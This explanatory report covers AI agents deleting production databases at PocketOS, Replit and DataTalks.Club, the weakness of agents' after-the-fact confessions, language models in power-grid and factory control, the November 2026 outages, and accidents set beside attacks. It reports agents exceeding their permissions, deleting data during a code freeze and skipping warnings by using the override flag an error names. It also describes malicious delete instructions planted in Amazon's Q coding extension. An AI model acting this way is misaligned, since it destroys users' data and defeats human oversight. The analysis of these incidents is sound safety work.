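A narrower token, the obvious alternative at PocketOS, is less certain to have worked. A token restricted to staging could not have touched production, but Crane needed this one to manage domains, and a company's public domains usually point to its live service. A token restricted to production might still have been able to delete the production volume, because none of the ordinary tokens Abdelwahab lists is limited to one kind of operation. PocketOS needed either a token that could only change domains or a place to store its token where the agent couldn't read it.

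At DataTalks.Club, a separate setup for the new website, as Claude had advised, would probably have prevented both the outage and the data loss. Reading the list of planned deletions would probably have prevented both too, because Grigorev teaches Terraform, according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, and would have recognised the database. He has since stopped letting agents run Terraform and reviews every plan himself. He also switched on deletion protection, so Amazon refuses to delete the database until somebody turns the protection off. An agent with enough permissions could turn it off too, but would have to do so as a separate, deliberate step before deleting the database.

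Crane's first demand is a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, for example by text message. That condition matters because an agent trying to finish its task may bypass a simple warning. Prisma, which makes database software, notes that when a warning stops an automated command, the error message often names the option that skips the warning, and the agent can then use it. Prisma also describes a case in which a request to add one field ended with 87 deleted tables because a settings file pointed to production.

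Requiring a person's approval isn't a complete answer either. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code accept 93% of its permission requests, and the programmer Simon Willison argues that people who must click "OK" every few steps will not stay careful. Grigorev saw the words `terraform destroy` and let the command run because it looked logical. A warning that the command would delete the production database would have given him a much better chance of catching the mistake than a request that only repeated the command.

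All three companies recovered their data from copies that they could not see or that an agent had told them did not exist. Other companies can't count on having such copies, so they need to test their backups and store them where the credential that can delete the data can't delete them. Grigorev now has an automated job that restores the latest backup every night and runs a simple query on the result, so that he learns of a broken backup before he needs it.

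### Why a confession is weak evidence

Crane later asked the agent why it had made the deletion. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presented this as the agent "on the record, in writing", and many news reports repeated it.

Parts of the reply can be checked. For example, Cursor's record of the session should show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation before it sent the command. But the usual explanation of the accident, that the agent mistook the volume for a staging volume, comes only from this reply. It is plausible because the agent was working in staging, but anyone who read the session afterwards could have suggested it from the same facts.

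A model writes such a reply in a new computation that starts from the text of the conversation, including its own earlier commands and the user's complaint. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that this second computation is not guaranteed to use whatever produced the original decision. It may build a likely story from the outcome. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model generates explanations the same way as any other answer, without special information about how it reached its earlier answer.

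The way an agent is questioned also shapes its answer. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, Lemkin asked the Replit agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze. The agent said it had, later wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and, when asked, rated the catastrophe at 95 out of 100. Lemkin also had it write an apology to Replit's support team, according to Goedecke's *Do not yell at the language model*. A model will usually express remorse when asked to, and the word "panicked" is not evidence of what happened inside it.

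A contrite explanation isn't a sign of good judgement either. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six language models tried to identify a teenager's answer, then explained their guesses after learning which answer was correct. The model with the most self-critical explanations mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114, but it was also the model most strongly influenced by stereotypes.

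There is, however, some evidence that larger models can partly identify what their decisions depend on. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own decision about it would change, and larger models did this more successfully. But one way of prompting made the explanations look more convincing while making them less faithful, so an explanation that a model writes when accused of a mistake may have the same problem.

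People have a similar weakness. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites 1977 experiments by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, in which healthy people explained their choices with reasons that were sensible but not the real ones, so an engineer's account of a deleted database also needs checking against the logs.

What an agent wrote before it acted is somewhat better evidence of its reasons than a confession written afterwards. Claude's announcement at DataTalks.Club came before anyone knew the command would do harm, so it can't be an excuse made up later, though it may be incomplete. The best test is to repeat the situation. An engineer could give the same model the same job a hundred times in a copy of PocketOS's staging environment, then another hundred times with a rule that covers all deletions instead of only git commands, and count how often it deletes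 the volume. If it deleted the volume far less often under the broader rule, the wording of the rule mattered, whatever the agent wrote in its confession.

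## AI in power, water and factory control

Operational technology (OT) means the computers that run power grids, waterworks, factories and other physical plant. An error in these systems can injure people or damage equipment, and a burst water main or cracked turbine can't be restored from a backup the way a deleted database can.

Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers, do much of this work. A PLC reads its sensors, runs its program and switches motors or valves. This cycle, called a scan, often repeats many times a second. If a wrong setting runs a pump against a closed valve until the pump overheats and fails, an engineer can reload the old program in minutes but has to wait for a new pump.

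Plant equipment often stays in service for decades, so an AI tool may have to read data from old machines. Timing also matters more than in most cloud services, because a controller that reacts half a second late may fail to stop a machine in time.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with Australia's cyber centre and seven other agencies. It concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because a model can invent plausible but false information, and an operator who believes it may damage equipment or create unsafe conditions.

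"Safety" in the guidance always means physical safety. Whether a boiler may keep running as its pressure rises is a safety decision. The sentence doesn't rule out language models for ordinary settings, but these are hard to separate from safety decisions in practice, since a pump speed chosen to save electricity also affects the pressure in the pipes.

CISA and its partners say that people are responsible for physical safety, whatever tools they use. They advise operators to limit how much AI controls equipment without human involvement, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. They also advise operators to decide in advance how poor the AI's output can get before the plant returns to ordinary automation or manual control.

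Manual control is a fallback only if staff still have the skills to use it. The guidance warns that heavy reliance on AI erodes those skills, and suggests training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a second sensor or the vibration of a machine.

The agencies also prefer that plants send data out to an AI system without giving it standing access to the plant's network. A tool connected this way can't send a command to a valve, whether by mistake or because an attacker controls it, but its output can still mislead the valve's operator.

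A day later, WaterISAC, the water sector's security information service, passed the guidance on to utilities in *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025). The notice stressed attacks on control systems.

### Control code that compiles and still fails

A language model that isn't connected to a plant can still affect it if an engineer loads code the model wrote. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 301 small tasks in Structured Text, a standard programming language for PLCs. The researchers ran each program and a reference program on the same inputs and compared the outputs after every scan. Across four ways of generating the code, 84% of the programs compiled, meaning the computer could translate and build them, but only 72% behaved correctly throughout. When the researchers simply prompted the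 models for code, the success rate fell from 87% on the shortest tasks to 49% on the longest.

The most common faults concerned when and how outputs changed, followed by arithmetic and timing. One program by GPT-4o controlled four outputs in a row. At each pulse, the first output should take a new value and every other output should take its neighbour's old one. The program updated the first output first, so the new value ran through the whole row:

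| | Four outputs |
|---|---|
| Before the pulse | 1 1 1 1 |
| Correct result when the new value is 0 | 0 1 1 1 |
| GPT-4o's result | 0 0 0 0 |

Two scans later, a reset made the outputs correct again. If each output held a valve open, the program would have signalled four valves to close when only one should have closed. A slow valve might hardly move in that time, but a fast relay would switch. A tester who checked only the final scan would have seen nothing wrong. That check missed 98 of the 157 failures that Chen and colleagues examined in this way.

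Their test compares one set of outputs with another and includes no machine. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected model-written programs to a simulated plant, where each command moved a device or workpiece and sensors reported the result. GPT-5.5 completed 84% of cases on easy tasks, which involve a single function, and the same share on medium tasks, which combine several functions in one job. On hard tasks, where separate jobs share equipment, it completed 25%, the best result of the six models.

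Kim and colleagues counted safety violations separately, because a program can break a safety rule while completing its task. On the hard tasks, GPT-5.5's programs broke a safety rule in 65% of the runs that involved positioning machinery and 32% of those that involved moving goods.

One example is a gripper that must hold a part before a lift rises. The program tells the gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the wait is 0.5 seconds and the gripper normally takes between 0.3 and 0.8 seconds to close, the lift will sometimes rise without the part. The commands are in the right order, but the program should have waited for the sensor that confirms the grip.

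Kim and colleagues also tried four methods that add checks and repairs to GPT-5.5's code, and found no consistent improvement. In one case, the AI system wrote both the program and the rules for verifying it, and made the same mistake in both. The program passed its checks but then waited forever, because it would not release a part until the receiving device confirmed that it had the part, and the device could only confirm this after the release.

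Newer models now exist and may do better on the hard tasks. The simulated plant may also be easier or harder to control than a real one, since nobody has compared its responses with measurements from real machines.

### Advice to grid operators

Before engineers change a power grid, they calculate the voltages and power flows that would result. Sometimes this power-flow calculation finds no solution, which can mean that the voltage would collapse. Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues (2026), in *RestoreBench*, gave seven models 46 such cases on each of two test grids. The models could adjust generator voltages, switch devices that support the voltage and change transformer settings. On the smaller grid, with 89 nodes, the results depended heavily on whether a model could test its moves in a simulator first:

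| Model | Cases solved with a fixed plan | Cases solved with a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.6% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50.0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 30.4% | 63.0% |

Without the simulator, most failed moves followed the rules but did not rescue the grid. The scores of 100% show less than they appear to, because Mansutti and colleagues used only cases with a known solution of ten moves or fewer, ran each model once per case, and did not require the final voltages to be within the normal range.

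In another experiment, models did worse at finding dangers that nobody had pointed out. In *PowerAgentBench-SS*, Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents which pairs of power lines would do the most harm if both failed. The test grid had 1,035 possible pairs, and an agent could check 80 of them before naming the worst 20. GPT-5.5 found six of the true worst 20 on average. A simple script that checked the pairs already carrying the most power found about ten, and GPT-5.5 had a tool that could have given it the same ranking.

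Mylonas and colleagues use the term "false-safe conclusion" for a claim, unsupported by any calculation, that a grid is secure when it is in danger. This is a silent failure, and it can happen even if the AI controls nothing.

### A permitted command that overloads a line

An invented example shows how a command can be valid and still break a physical limit. Three identical lines bring 240 megawatts (MW) to a city, and each can safely carry 100 MW. An AI assistant recommends disconnecting one of them for maintenance. The line exists, the operator has permission and the switch works, so the control system accepts the command. The power then divides equally among the lines that are left:

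| Lines in service | Load on each line | Share of its limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 MW | 80% |
| 2 | 120 MW | 120% |
| 1 | 240 MW | 240% |

Two lines can't carry the load for long. If protective equipment disconnects one of them, the remaining line carries more than twice its limit and soon disconnects too, and the city loses this supply. The assistant should first have arranged to reduce the flow to 200 MW, for example by starting a power station inside the city. A power-flow calculation can detect the overload, unlike a check of the operator's permissions.

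An agent can also cause harm by checking the effects of an action only after taking it. In a case from *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a user tells an agent to disconnect a line and report any problems. The agent disconnects it, finds that the voltage is too high at two points, turns down some generators and confirms that the problem is gone. This works well in a simulator, but on a real grid customers' equipment would have been exposed to the high voltage before the agent corrected it.

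When a utility has switched off power lines that might start a wildfire, operators have reason to decide quickly whether to switch off a few more, which can sometimes relieve the rest of the grid. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (Chehade and Zhu, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, on choosing those extra lines. In half of the scenarios, the full power-flow calculation failed for the grid as the model's plan would have left it. Training the model on worked solutions cut the failure rate to less than 10%, but a small conventional neural network failed even less often. CISA's advice to ask first whether an established tool would do the job seems sound here.

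### Why no accident has come to light

A news search for cases of a language model misconfiguring a working plant found only attacks and tests of attacks. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven American states within six months, but nobody has publicly attributed the incidents to AI.

Gartner's *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026) forecasts such a shutdown by 2028. Gartner analyst Wam Voster, quoted by IT-Online, thinks the cause may be "a well-intentioned engineer, a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal". Moonwell's wrong price shows that a misplaced decimal is realistic. Gartner is a consultancy that sells advice on technology risks, so it has an interest in the subject.

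Few plants may have let a language model send commands, which would explain the lack of accidents in which a model itself sends a wrong one. According to CISA, the AI in plants is usually a predictive model that looks for signs of wear, while language models typically run on business networks.

Independent safety systems may also stop an error before it does harm. A relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, regardless of the controller's commands, and a protective relay disconnects an overloaded line. The plant would then record an unexplained shutdown, which few people would call an AI accident. No one knows how often this has happened.

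Accidents that follow from bad AI advice would be the hardest to find. Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* describes well-meaning employees who experiment with ChatGPT to improve a control system's performance. If one of them typed in a bad setting from a chatbot, an investigator would find a human error in the plant's log. CISA recommends recording an AI system's actions under its own identity, but that helps only if the AI is connected to the plant. Otherwise, the investigator would have to ask the employee where the setting came from.

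### Adviser or controller

Even ordinary weather can set off many alarms in a grid control room, as Kroposki (2025) notes in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*. A model that reads all the alarms and suggests a common cause could save operators time when they must act quickly. In Mansutti and colleagues' test on the smaller grid, GPT-5.6 Sol with a simulator typically took about a minute and a half and cost 47 cents per case, for work that engineers do by trial and error. Power plants already use AI to spot faulty equipment and plan maintenance, as Wills describes in *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants*.

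CISA illustrates low-risk use with a hypothetical plant where AI warns of generator failures 30 days ahead. The AI can read data but can't change anything, and the risk CISA names is replacing a part too early. A missed warning could be worse if staff have stopped making their own inspections. False alarms would add to the overload the AI is meant to relieve.

A February post on Energy Central, a site for the power industry, argues that an AI agent should never control the high-voltage grid. Its reason is that nobody can definitively audit a language model or fix a fault in it, since the same problem may return in a slightly different form. The post also opposes changing North American security rules to give agents the access now reserved for employees who have passed a background check and completed training. It does not object to staff using AI in their work.

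Human operators can't be fully audited either, so this argument alone would rule them out too. A stronger reason for caution is that many control rooms might use the same model and make the same mistake during the same storm, which is much less likely with separate human crews.

Limiting AI to giving advice works only if the operator can recognise bad advice. An operator in the middle of a storm may approve recommendations as readily as users of Claude Code approve its permission requests. An automatic power-flow calculation should therefore test each recommendation before the operator sees it. That would catch the overloaded lines in the example above, but not a false conclusion that the grid is safe, because there is no command to test. Operators therefore need to keep running their ordinary screening programs even when the model detects no danger.

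## The November 2026 outages and the fear of an attack

Seven large computer systems failed between 12 and 17 November 2026, including the network that American air traffic controllers rely on. Many people suspected hackers, and some suspected an out-of-control AI. Investigators have reported no sign of either. But AI probably contributed indirectly to at least one of the failures, by finding security flaws that engineers then hurried to repair.

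### Six days of failures

The Indian Express' *US security communications network goes down, 'code orange' issued* lists all seven. The times below for Microsoft come from IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). The flight figures come from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), as reported in MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*.

| November | System | Length | Reach |
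|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 | Microsoft 365 (email and office software) | 23 hours 50 minutes | Users in more than 70 countries |
| 13 | US air traffic | More than 4 hours without departures | 17 of 22 regional control centres; about 12,462 cancelled flights |
| 13–14 | Workday (payroll and staff records) | Unclear | Thousands of companies |
| 16 | Chase | Several hours | Delayed payments, also for customers of other banks |
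| 16 | United Airlines | Less than a day | Crew and flight-planning apps |
| 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) internal network | At least three days | Most staff told to stay away on the first night |
| 17 | Apple | Unclear | Sign-in, App Store, Apple Pay |

The Microsoft outage may have done the most harm. Some British hospitals cancelled operations, and the Anderson Economic Group estimated losses of about $7 billion. The FAA notes that the ground stop did not cause every cancellation that day.

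### Microsoft's explanation

Microsoft explained its outage in three stages, which are easy to mistake for three different causes. The first explanation, which Hindustan Times reported while engineers were still at work, described a symptom. Healthy servers had begun to fail automatic checks, and their work moved to other servers, which then had problems too. Microsoft next blamed "an issue during an earlier network capacity upgrade". On 16 November, executive vice-president Charles Lamanna summarised a preliminary incident report that traced the fault to a software fix from July.

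The last two explanations are harder to reconcile. The July defect was worst on newer servers with more processor cores. The capacity upgrade may have consisted of these servers, but that is an inference.

The fix was for the gateway servers, which handle connections to Microsoft 365 before they reach services such as email. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*, the fix caused lock contention, in which many tasks wait for the same resource and work stalls. Microsoft's load tests had focused on weaker machines with fewer cores, where the problem was milder. The fix then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

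Two things had changed by 12 November. Microsoft's meeting software, Teams, had switched to the same gateway about 15 hours before the outage, and nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service. An invented gateway with 100 servers shows why the combination mattered. Suppose that the defect stops any server loaded above 75%:

| Situation | Total work, in fully loaded servers | Servers running | Load on each |
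|---|---|---|---|
| Normal peak | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| 14 servers missing | 60 | 86 | 70% |
| Teams added | 66 | 100 | 66% |
| Both | 66 | 86 | 77% |
| Ten servers have stopped | 66 | 76 | 87% |

Only the combination crosses the limit, but each server that stops then adds work to the rest. At Microsoft, more than 80% of the gateway's servers stopped responding in less than two hours. Barriers between groups of servers should have contained the failure but did not, "due to a separate issue" that Lamanna did not describe. The usual tools for undoing a change could not reverse one that was months old, so engineers had to build a new update. A load test on the newest servers in July would have had a good chance of exposing the defect.

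Microsoft called the outage "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI". Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*, reports only that the company ruled out AI agents. On that version, a coding assistant could still have helped to write the July fix. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI was writing as much as 30% of the company's code. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), the final incident report also ruled out the use of AI tools, which seems to settle the point, though outsiders can't check it. Woodruff (2026), who warns about unreviewed AI code in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, concedes that nobody can trace any of the November outages to such code.

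### What the other organisations said

The ground stop came after L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's communications network, installed a new router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, while replacing a copper line with fibre. The network then received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and old equipment across the country became unstable. It recovered after L3Harris blocked the El Dorado site and another in Amarillo, Texas.

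Some people blamed SMART, an AI tool that suggests routes to controllers and had gone live at all 22 centres days earlier. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said there was "no possible way" it had played a role, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Is Outrunning America's Cyber Defenses, And Washington Has No Plan* (2026).

Chase blamed a software bug in its on-premises hardware systems. An FBI official traced the outage to a software release earlier that day. Lichtenberg adds that customers of Bank of America, Wells Fargo and US Bank reported delays on transactions involving Chase. A single failure may therefore account for much of what the press called the banking outages.

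The NSA mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance". The Indian Express found no stated cause for the United and Apple failures. For Workday, it found only one unconfirmed timeline, which attributes the outage to a backup or disaster-recovery test.

### Patches for flaws that AI found

In WTVR's *Warner on recent tech outages*, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, compares security flaws to leaking pipes and says that companies that used to find one leak a month may now find 100 in a day because they search with AI. According to Head Topics' *Bank Regulators Probe JPMorgan Chase Outage as AI-Driven Patching Strains Systems* (2026), Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Forlini's *'A failure of implementation'* (2026) reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 employees,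 to patch flaws that Anthropic's model Mythos had exposed.

Attackers can use the same AI tools to find these flaws, so companies install emergency patches within hours, often without full testing. These patches tend to change components that many other programs depend on, and a program that relied on the old behaviour may then fail to start.

The evidence that this happened is strongest for the NSA. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on television that the agency had been patching flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, and that afterwards some systems did not come back up. AI tools had helped researchers exploit those flaws. But the patch may not be the whole explanation. Freedom Bunker's *Something Is Very Wrong At The NSA* (2026) cites a source who told The Record that the network had been unstable for weeks.

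The evidence is less direct for the banks. A spokesperson for Warner told Forlini that botched patches were linked to both the NSA and banking outages. Forlini also cites a Washington Sun report that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress the same. But Chase has mentioned only a bug, and the software release could have been a security patch or an ordinary update. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, plans its own detailed review.

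Nobody has published comparable evidence for the other five systems. Warner said that the air traffic failure had nothing to do with patching, and Duffy said that the phone company was retiring the copper line. Microsoft's July fix repaired an earlier gateway problem that the company did not describe as a security flaw. Clayton and Secretary of State Marco Rubio therefore overstated the evidence on 18 November when they attributed all of the week's failures to patching. Warner's written statement from the day before was more careful. IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* reports that the statement called the assessment preliminary and established no common cause.

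If Clayton is right, the NSA outage is an example of Hoffmann's integration harm. The AI tools exposed a real weakness, as people wanted them to, and the repair caused the damage.

### Could more careful patching have prevented the outages?

Amit Shah, who runs the software company InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that the outages were "a failure of implementation". The AI may not identify what else a fix will break, and the person who approves the patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it affects. On this view, companies sped up the search for flaws without speeding up testing.

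Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance sees the disruption as a phase that companies have to go through. Disruption from repairs is a nuisance, but a major failure would be worse. He expects the number of flaws to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar argument, comparing JPMorgan's trouble to a sore arm after a vaccination (Phillips, 2026, *Bessent Downplays Bank Outage Fears*).

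Simple arithmetic supports Steinhauer up to a point. If each patch has a probability p of breaking something, and the patches fail independently, then

Chance of at least one failure among n patches = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each patch has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a failure, ten patches carry a 1% chance of at least one failure and 1,000 patches carry a 63% chance, even if the company is as careful as ever with each one.

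But Steinhauer also admits that staff don't always have time to test every update fully, which raises p. Companies can also limit the reach of a bad patch by installing it on a few machines first and checking that they restart, but attackers may strike in the meantime. According to a researcher quoted by Head Topics, 100,000 flaws were publicly disclosed in 2026, and attackers are known to have used 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. Many patches could probably have waited a day for a test, though nobody knows in advance which ones. So the rush made some extra outages hard to avoid, but not outages that stop a whole network for days.

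### Why people suspected an attack

AI-assisted hacking did increase that autumn. On 13 November, the day of the ground stop, the FBI published a warning about ARTEX, a program that connects AI agents to outside language models and automates break-ins. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that some attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. In South Korea, attackers used ARTEX to steal personal data on about 67,000 people from financial institutions. Three weeks before the warning, *Rogue AI Agents Accessing U.S. Bank Accounts* (Leeman, 2026) described reports that major American banks were detecting unauthorised agents in customers' accounts.

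The air traffic failure also resembled an attack, because the new routers accidentally flooded the network with connection attempts, which attackers often do to take a network offline. During the Microsoft outage, the company's status account announced too early that the problem was over, which probably hurt public trust.

The timing also looked suspicious. At a congressional hearing, Representative Nick LaLota asked Clayton whether five outages in one week could be a coincidence, at a time of tension with Iran, China and Russia. Clayton's gut feeling was that they were a coincidence. Large outages are common enough to make this plausible. Woodruff cites a tracker that recorded 19 significant outages in 2026 at four cloud companies, or about one every two and a half weeks. Many more companies run large systems, and the press was probably quicker to report smaller failures after two spectacular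 ones. Outages can also cluster without coordination when a flaw is published and many companies patch it at once.

### What administration officials said

Some of the alarm came from the government. On 12 November, as the Microsoft outage began, Bessent claimed that Iran had used a Chinese AI model in cyberattacks that knocked out refrigeration at French supermarkets. He also predicted "a big incident somewhere in the world". Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) notes that Bessent offered no evidence that Iran had used a Chinese model. The same day, the president's AI task force discussed how to get banks, energy firms and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

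These warnings were about AI attacks in general, and none of the officials attributed the outages to an attack. On the afternoon of the ground stop, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin saw no indication of a threat but would not rule anything out. Three days later, he said he was 98% certain there was no cyberattack and called the incidents "all individually unrelated".

In the same interview, Mullin passed on a theory from one unnamed person in the technology industry that AI programs which write and repair their own code were overwhelming old systems. Mullin gave no evidence for it. In one version of Lichtenberg's headline, this became bank accounts "under attack from rogue AI", although Mullin had described an accident. The AI critic Gary Marcus shared the intuition of Mullin's contact and doubted that the companies were being fully candid. He said outside researchers may be able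 to use public logs to investigate the failures.

### The evidence in each case

| System | Main evidence of an accident | Still unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | Records date the defect to July; removing it restored service | What disabled the barriers between server groups, which Lamanna's summary leaves out |
| Air traffic | The flood came from two known sites and the network recovered when L3Harris blocked them | Whether the installation, the settings or the routers were at fault |
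| Chase | The failure followed a software release on the same day | What the release contained |
| NSA | Systems failed to restart after a patch | Why the repair took days |
| Workday, United, Apple | No public sign of intruders | The cause |

The cause of Microsoft's outage is the most certain because the company found the faulty change, can explain how it stopped the servers, and restored them by reversing it. The evidence on the air traffic outage shows where the flood began but not why. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the router's maker, said of its devices that "They did not fail", according to The Vanguard USA's *FAA Traces Nationwide Ground Stop to New Routers* (2026). Sabotage remains unlikely because the network has no connection to the internet, according to Jalopnik's *Router In Arkansas Sparked FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop*, so an attacker would have needed somebody inside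 an FAA facility. Duffy said that investigators had recreated the circumstances of the failure.

The NSA's network is cut off from the internet too, but the only accounts outsiders have of what happened on it come from officials and anonymous sources. Finding no sign of intruders is weak evidence against an attack by itself, since a skilled intruder tries not to be seen. It is stronger evidence when a recent change also explains the failure, which is why the last row of the table is the least certain.

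Mistaking an accident for an attack can itself cause harm. Regulators contacted banks within minutes of the Chase outage to check that it was contained and not a cyberattack, and one source told Head Topics that the regulators asked banks to tell customers not to panic. On the same day, Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve warned that AI agents could move deposits so fast that a bank run would unfold in minutes. A false rumour of an attack could therefore harm a sound bank far more than a few hours of delayed payments would.

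Mistaking an attack for a technical fault, such as a bad patch, gives the intruder more time. JPMorgan later disclosed that attackers had targeted some of its outside suppliers, though it said this was unrelated to the outage. In another case, FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* reports that the Treasury's financial crimes unit took some of its systems offline because an unauthorised user had got in.

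## How severe accidents are beside deliberate attacks

When Chase's systems failed in November 2026, regulators quickly asked whether somebody had attacked the bank. The question matters more if attacks do more harm than accidents. One way to test whether they do is to compare cases that share a weak point and differ only in intent.

Moonwell's wrong price has a deliberate counterpart at Mango Markets, a crypto exchange where a trader withdrew most of the deposits in October 2022 after driving up a price that the exchange's oracle reported. Replit's agent, which deleted data, can be compared with a version of Amazon's Q coding extension that contained an attacker's instructions to delete data. The bad dependency "huggingface-cli", an invented package name, can be compared with rand-user-agent, a real package whose tampered versions gave attackers hidden access to developers' computers.

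| Weak point | Case | Loss | Reach | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong price | Moonwell (accident) | About $2.68 million | 181 borrowers | Plan to repay under 12% at once and the rest over up to a year |
| Wrong price | Mango Markets (deliberate) | Over $110 million | Most users' deposits | About $67 million returned |
| Agent that can delete data | Replit (accident) | Records on about 2,400 executives and companies | One customer | Data recovered |
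| Agent that can delete data | Amazon Q extension (attack) | None known | At most about a million installations | Clean version within about a week |
| Package nobody checked | "huggingface-cli" (accident) | A few minutes per failed installation | 30,000 downloads in three months, once a researcher had registered the name | Nothing to undo |
| Package nobody checked | rand-user-agent (attack) | Unknown | Over 45,000 downloads a week | Stolen passwords stay stolen |

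These are well-documented cases, not a random sample, so they show how intent can change the harm but not how often it does.

### The wrong price

The CFTC (2023), the American derivatives regulator, alleged that the trader, Avraham Eisenberg, took more than $110 million from Mango Markets. That is about 41 times what Moonwell's borrowers lost. Kristin Johnson, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson Regarding CFTC Action Against Market Manipulation* (2023) that the scheme essentially bankrupted the platform. Moonwell stayed in business, with bad debt of about 2% of its assets.

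Chance limited the damage at Moonwell, because the error priced one token too low and so mainly hurt people who had used that token as collateral. An attacker who manipulates a price can choose the platform, the direction of the error and when to withdraw the money.

However, the money was easier to recover at Mango Markets. Eisenberg returned about $67 million and kept about $47 million, so users as a group got back nearly 60%. In exchange, the platform had to agree not to pursue a criminal investigation. Moonwell had no single party to bargain with, because many competing bots had taken the collateral.

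The SEC, the American securities regulator, stated in its complaint that Mango's token lost about 90% of its value after the peak. That figure overstates the lasting damage, because most of the fall only reversed the artificial rise. The CFTC put that rise at more than 13-fold, and a token that goes from $1 to $13 and then loses 90% is worth $1.30.

The legal status of the case is also unsettled. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reports that a judge overturned Eisenberg's fraud and manipulation convictions and acquitted him of a third charge. The judge found insufficient evidence that Eisenberg had made false representations to the platform. The ruling concerns whether the conduct was a crime and does not make the withdrawals accidental.

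### The deleted data

In the second pair, the accident did more damage than the attack, even though Replit's customer recovered the data. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) confirms that Amazon distributed the malicious code to customers in version 1.84.0, but a syntax error stopped it from running. According to AWS, it changed nothing in any customer's systems. Amazon avoided the damage but did distribute unsafe code, contrary to Al Hasan and Biswas, who write that it narrowly avoided doing so.

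The attack could have affected far more people than the Replit case, which affected one customer. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* reports that the extension had nearly one million installations. Amazon published the tampered version on 17 July 2025, noticed suspicious activity on 23 July and released a clean version the next day. Not every user would have installed the update in that week, but if the code had worked on even one installation in a thousand, it would have hit nearly 1,000 developers.

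Amazon's mistake with the GitHub token made the attack possible, but an error in the attacker's code protected Amazon's customers. The attack therefore did less damage than many accidents, though companies can't count on future attackers making similar errors.

### The bad dependency

Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed 547 coding failures, only one of which involved a package the AI had invented. This may be partly because few people publicly report an installation that simply failed.

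The difference in reach is easier to estimate. "huggingface-cli" drew about 2,300 downloads a week, while rand-user-agent had about twenty times as many. These counts include automated downloads, so neither is the number of victims. The gap still makes sense, because a tampered update goes to people who already use and trust the package, whereas an invented name reaches only people who get it from a model or copy it from someone who did.

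The attack is also harder to undo. Deleting rand-user-agent doesn't make a copied password safe again, so a victim has to replace every credential on the computer. Nobody has estimated the total loss. Underhill (2026), in *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, reports that attacks through suppliers, a category much wider than software packages, were the second most expensive way into a company, after fraud by telephone and text message at an average of $5.29 million per breach.

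### What an attacker adds

An accident strikes wherever the error happens to be, while an attacker looks for the place where it pays most. Suppose that 100 systems share the same weakness. One holds $10 million and each of the other 99 holds $10,000:

Average loss from a random accident = ($10,000,000 + 99 × $10,000) ÷ 100 = $109,900

Loss from an attack on the richest system = $10,000,000

With these invented figures, the attack costs 91 times as much as the average accident, though both involve the same weakness. The real ratio would usually be smaller because the richest system tends to be the best protected.

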